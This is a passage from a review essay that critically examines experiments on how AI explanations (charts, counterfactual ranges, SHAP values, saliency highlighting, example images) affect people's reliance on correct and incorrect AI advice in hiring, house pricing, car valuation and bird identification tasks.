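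The charts didn't make the wrong scores seem more surprising, but they raised perceived understanding from 2.58 to 3.04 out of 5. People who saw the charts stayed closer to the wrong scores than people who didn't, while the charts made almost no difference to how closely people followed the accurate scores. The difference between these two effects is statistically significant (p = 0.007, calculated from the reported test statistic), but the harm was small, with the charts accounting for about 3% of the variation in how far people moved from the wrong scores.

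Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that people may find an explanation convincing just because it is there. The content could also have persuaded them, since each chart gave specific reasons for the low score, and someone who doesn't know what grade the employer wants can't be sure that the chart is wrong. Comparing these explanations with placebic ones would help separate the two possibilities. The researchers had predicted the opposite result, and the finding came from an exploratory analysis. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a similar pattern, also from an exploratory analysis. Explanations written by a language model made people rely on an AI more, and much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong.

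Hunsicker and colleagues also conclude that surprise leads people to trust wrong scores less and move away from them. This is plausible, but participants said how surprising each score was only after they had rated the applicant. Someone who has just given an applicant 60 will naturally say that a score of 20 was unexpected, whatever led them to 60. The researchers had also originally planned to test whether perceived competence explained these effects, and gave surprise that role only while writing the paper.

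These two experiments point to a conflict for designers. A company wants to explain a surprising result so that customers don't lose trust, but a surprised user may be about to catch a mistake. If a lending model rejects an applicant whom a loan officer expected it to approve, a good explanation would help the officer find out whether she or the model is wrong. An explanation that only makes the rejection seem less strange would remove a reason to check.

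### When part of the file is missing

People can be surprised by a wrong score only if they have enough information to form an expectation. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* found that counterfactuals giving a range of values increased reliance, and it also tested what happens when some information is missing. The 236 online participants estimated house prices in the Netherlands with an AI's help. A single-value counterfactual might be that the AI's estimate would be €50,000 lower if the living area were 95 square metres, while a range might run from 90 to 100 square metres.

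The experiment had three stages. In the first, participants saw the AI's estimate and any explanation for each of 20 houses before giving their own estimate. In the second, they guessed both the true price and the AI's estimate for another 20 houses, then saw the answers and the explanation. In the last, they saw only descriptions of 30 houses and chose, for each one, whether to estimate the price themselves or let the AI do it. Smaller errors gave them a better chance of winning a £50 gift card.

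The increase in reliance was significant only for the half of the houses whose ten features were all visible. The researchers hid three features of the other houses. Every group chose the AI for most of those houses, and the groups did not differ significantly.

An example with invented numbers shows why hiding information could remove the effect. Suppose someone expects their own estimate to be €50,000 off if they see all ten features and €90,000 off if they see only seven. They expect the AI to be €60,000 off, until explanations persuade them that it would be only €40,000 off. With ten features, they switch from their own estimate to the AI's, but with seven they would have chosen the AI's anyway, so the explanations don't affect their choice.

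This account fits the results, but the evidence for it is incomplete. The effects with and without hidden features may differ only by chance. People may also have found it harder to apply what they had learned from the explanations when the relevant features were hidden.

It is also unclear whether the extra reliance came from understanding the AI better. In the second stage, people who had seen ranges were no better at guessing the AI's estimates than anyone else. Relying on the AI was probably sensible, because people tended to make larger errors when they estimated prices themselves. But the researchers used only one model, so they couldn't test whether people would have relied less on a worse one.

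A detail missing from a bank officer's screen may also be missing from the model's data. If both lack the applicant's income, the officer has less reason to prefer the model's answer, but she may still prefer it because she feels unsure of her own. An explanation would help her more if it showed that the model's data also lacked the income.

### Who is responsible for the answer?

People may also check less if they feel the decision belongs to the AI. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) bases this idea on accountability theory, which holds that people think more carefully when they expect to have to justify a judgement. An explanation might weaken that motive by making the AI look like a colleague who has already done the reasoning.

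In a March 2025 experiment, 200 online participants judged whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. They could change their first answers after seeing an AI's advice, and about half of them also saw SHAP explanations. The model was originally 98% accurate, but the researchers altered some of its input data so that it was right only half the time. They counted *harmful switches*, from a right answer to the AI's wrong one, and *helpful switches*, from a wrong answer to the AI's right one. Participants never learned how well they were doing.

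On average, people made 1.0 harmful switches and 0.6 helpful ones, so the advice made their decisions slightly worse. This could happen even if they were no more likely to follow bad advice than good advice. Someone who gets eight of the 12 cars right alone would have about four right answers that the AI wrongly contradicts and only two wrong answers that it corrects. Switching in a random quarter of these cases would produce, on average, one harmful switch and 0.5 helpful ones.

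After the task, participants rated how clearly the AI had shown its reasoning (*perceived transparency*), how competent it was (*competence-based trust*) and how responsible it was for the outcome. Matschak and colleagues estimated how these ratings related to harmful switches. In the table, a positive number means people who found the AI more transparent tended to make more harmful switches. The numbers appear to be in standard deviations.

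| Link between perceived transparency and harmful switches | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Through greater trust in the AI's competence | +0.21 |
| Through giving the AI more responsibility | +0.22 |
| With trust and responsibility held constant | −0.26 |
| Total | +0.17 |

Matschak and colleagues conclude that transparency helps people avoid bad advice, but that it also makes them trust the AI more and take less responsibility, which outweighs the benefit.

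The experiment gives only limited support to this conclusion, because the researchers randomly assigned only the explanations. Explanations raised perceived transparency. But judging by the reported correlations (all about 0.1), people who saw explanations did not differ significantly from those who didn't in trust, in how much responsibility they gave the AI or in harmful switches. The difference in harmful switches was roughly 0.3 of a switch over 12 cars, which could easily be due to chance.

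The links among the ratings could also run the other way. In one item, people rated whether the outcome was the "responsibility (contribution)" of the AI. Those who had switched to the AI's answers more often could have agreed simply because it was true. Perceived transparency was also about as strongly related to helpful switches (0.17), which suggests people who found the AI clear followed it more in general.

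Matschak and colleagues suggest reminding users that the final decision is theirs, or asking them to justify accepting the AI's advice, but they did not test either idea. In the hiring experiment that Romeo and Conti reviewed, stressing people's responsibility did not make them check more. A reminder may do little if nobody will ask the user for a reason.

### Blurred birds

Harder tasks might make explanations more useful, as they seemed to in the mazes, but this may depend on the kind of explanation. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* compared how 274 people identified birds in 12 photographs, some clear and others partly hidden, pixelated or badly lit. Everyone had a reference picture of each species. They answered, saw the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. The AI was right about seven of the 12 birds.

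One group saw no explanation. Another saw the photograph with highlighting on the pixels that had most influenced the AI. A third saw the two most similar photographs from the AI's training data, and a fourth saw those two photographs with highlighting.

| | No explanation | Highlighting | Examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct before advice | 59.7% | 61.4% | 58.1% | 57.8% |
| Correct after advice | 66.9% | 65.5% | 65.4% | 63.4% |
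| Relative AI reliance | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.73 |

People who saw examples, with or without highlighting, accepted more of the AI's corrections than people who saw highlighting alone. But they also gave up more of their right answers than people who saw no explanation. Both differences were statistically significant, but they largely cancelled out, so all four groups had similar final scores.

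Advice improved accuracy more on the clear photographs than on the poor ones. On the poor ones, none of the differences between explanations was statistically significant, but people who were weaker at the task appeared to gain most from examples, while those who were better at it appeared to get worse with any explanation and improve without one. If these differences are real, they would be a good reason to match the explanation to both the user and the task.

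The stronger participants were better at choosing between their own answer and the AI's on the poor photographs, scoring higher on both reliance rates. They may have paid closer attention when the task was hard, as the cost-benefit account would predict. However, splitting 12 photographs by difficulty leaves very few disagreements between each person and the AI from which to calculate the rates. When someone had none, the researchers set that person's rate to 0.5, which could distort the comparison.

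In a second part, participants had to work out what the AI had suggested for four new photographs from the explanation alone. When the AI was wrong, people with good examples guessed its answer about 34 percentage points more often than people with good highlighting. This doesn't necessarily mean they understood the AI better, because someone can match the example photographs to a reference picture and identify the species without learning why the AI chose it. This also helps explain why examples didn't protect people from bad advice. Two clear photographs of the wrong species show which species the AI chose, and may make the mistake look reasonable.

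Having many variables can make a task difficult, just as a blurred photograph can. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) describes research that defines complexity by the number of variables, with four as low, eight as medium and 12 as high. People relied more on AI as the number rose, apparently to reduce their mental workload. In the housing experiment, people relied on the AI when they had too little information, so having too much may have a similar effect. Real medical datasets can have hundreds of variables, but only one of the studies in the survey's main comparison reported how complex its task was.

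### What a 14-minute task leaves out

Participants spent an average of about 13 minutes on the hiring study and 14 minutes on the 12 cars. They worked alone, in one sitting, on decisions that affected nobody. A loan officer works under different conditions, some of which could change how she uses an explanation.

Time pressure can change what an explanation does because it leaves people less time to check it. In a pathology experiment with 28 participants, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured how much weight people gave to an AI's advice, from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it completely). The average rose from 0.48 without time pressure to 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). The comparison doesn't show how explanations affected this.

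*Raising the Stakes* (2025) found that when the stakes were higher, people took longer to decide but tended to give up more of their right answers when the AI was wrong. The second result was only a trend, but it suggests that people don't always use the extra time to look for the AI's mistakes, even though higher stakes should make checking more worthwhile. Someone who is afraid of being wrong may also find it safer to agree with the AI.

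An officer also uses the same system for months, during which she may learn which kinds of application the model gets wrong, or stop reading explanations that have never changed her mind. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) points out that researchers usually measure accuracy, reliance and trust straight after people use a system. The few exceptions it mentions include a field study in which logistics professionals gradually came to trust an AI they knew was imperfect, and a study of chess players in which improvement depended on how they used the AI's feedback. Even these studies looked at how people used the AI and didn't measure whether they could still reason well without it.

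Finally, an officer may have to defend her decision to a manager, a regulator or the applicant. Accountability theory predicts that this would make her read the explanation more carefully. But she could also defend her decision by copying the model's reasons into the rejection letter without checking them. Researchers could test which effect is stronger by telling some participants that they would have to justify their decisions to the person affected, and recording whether they caught more of the AI's mistakes than the others did.
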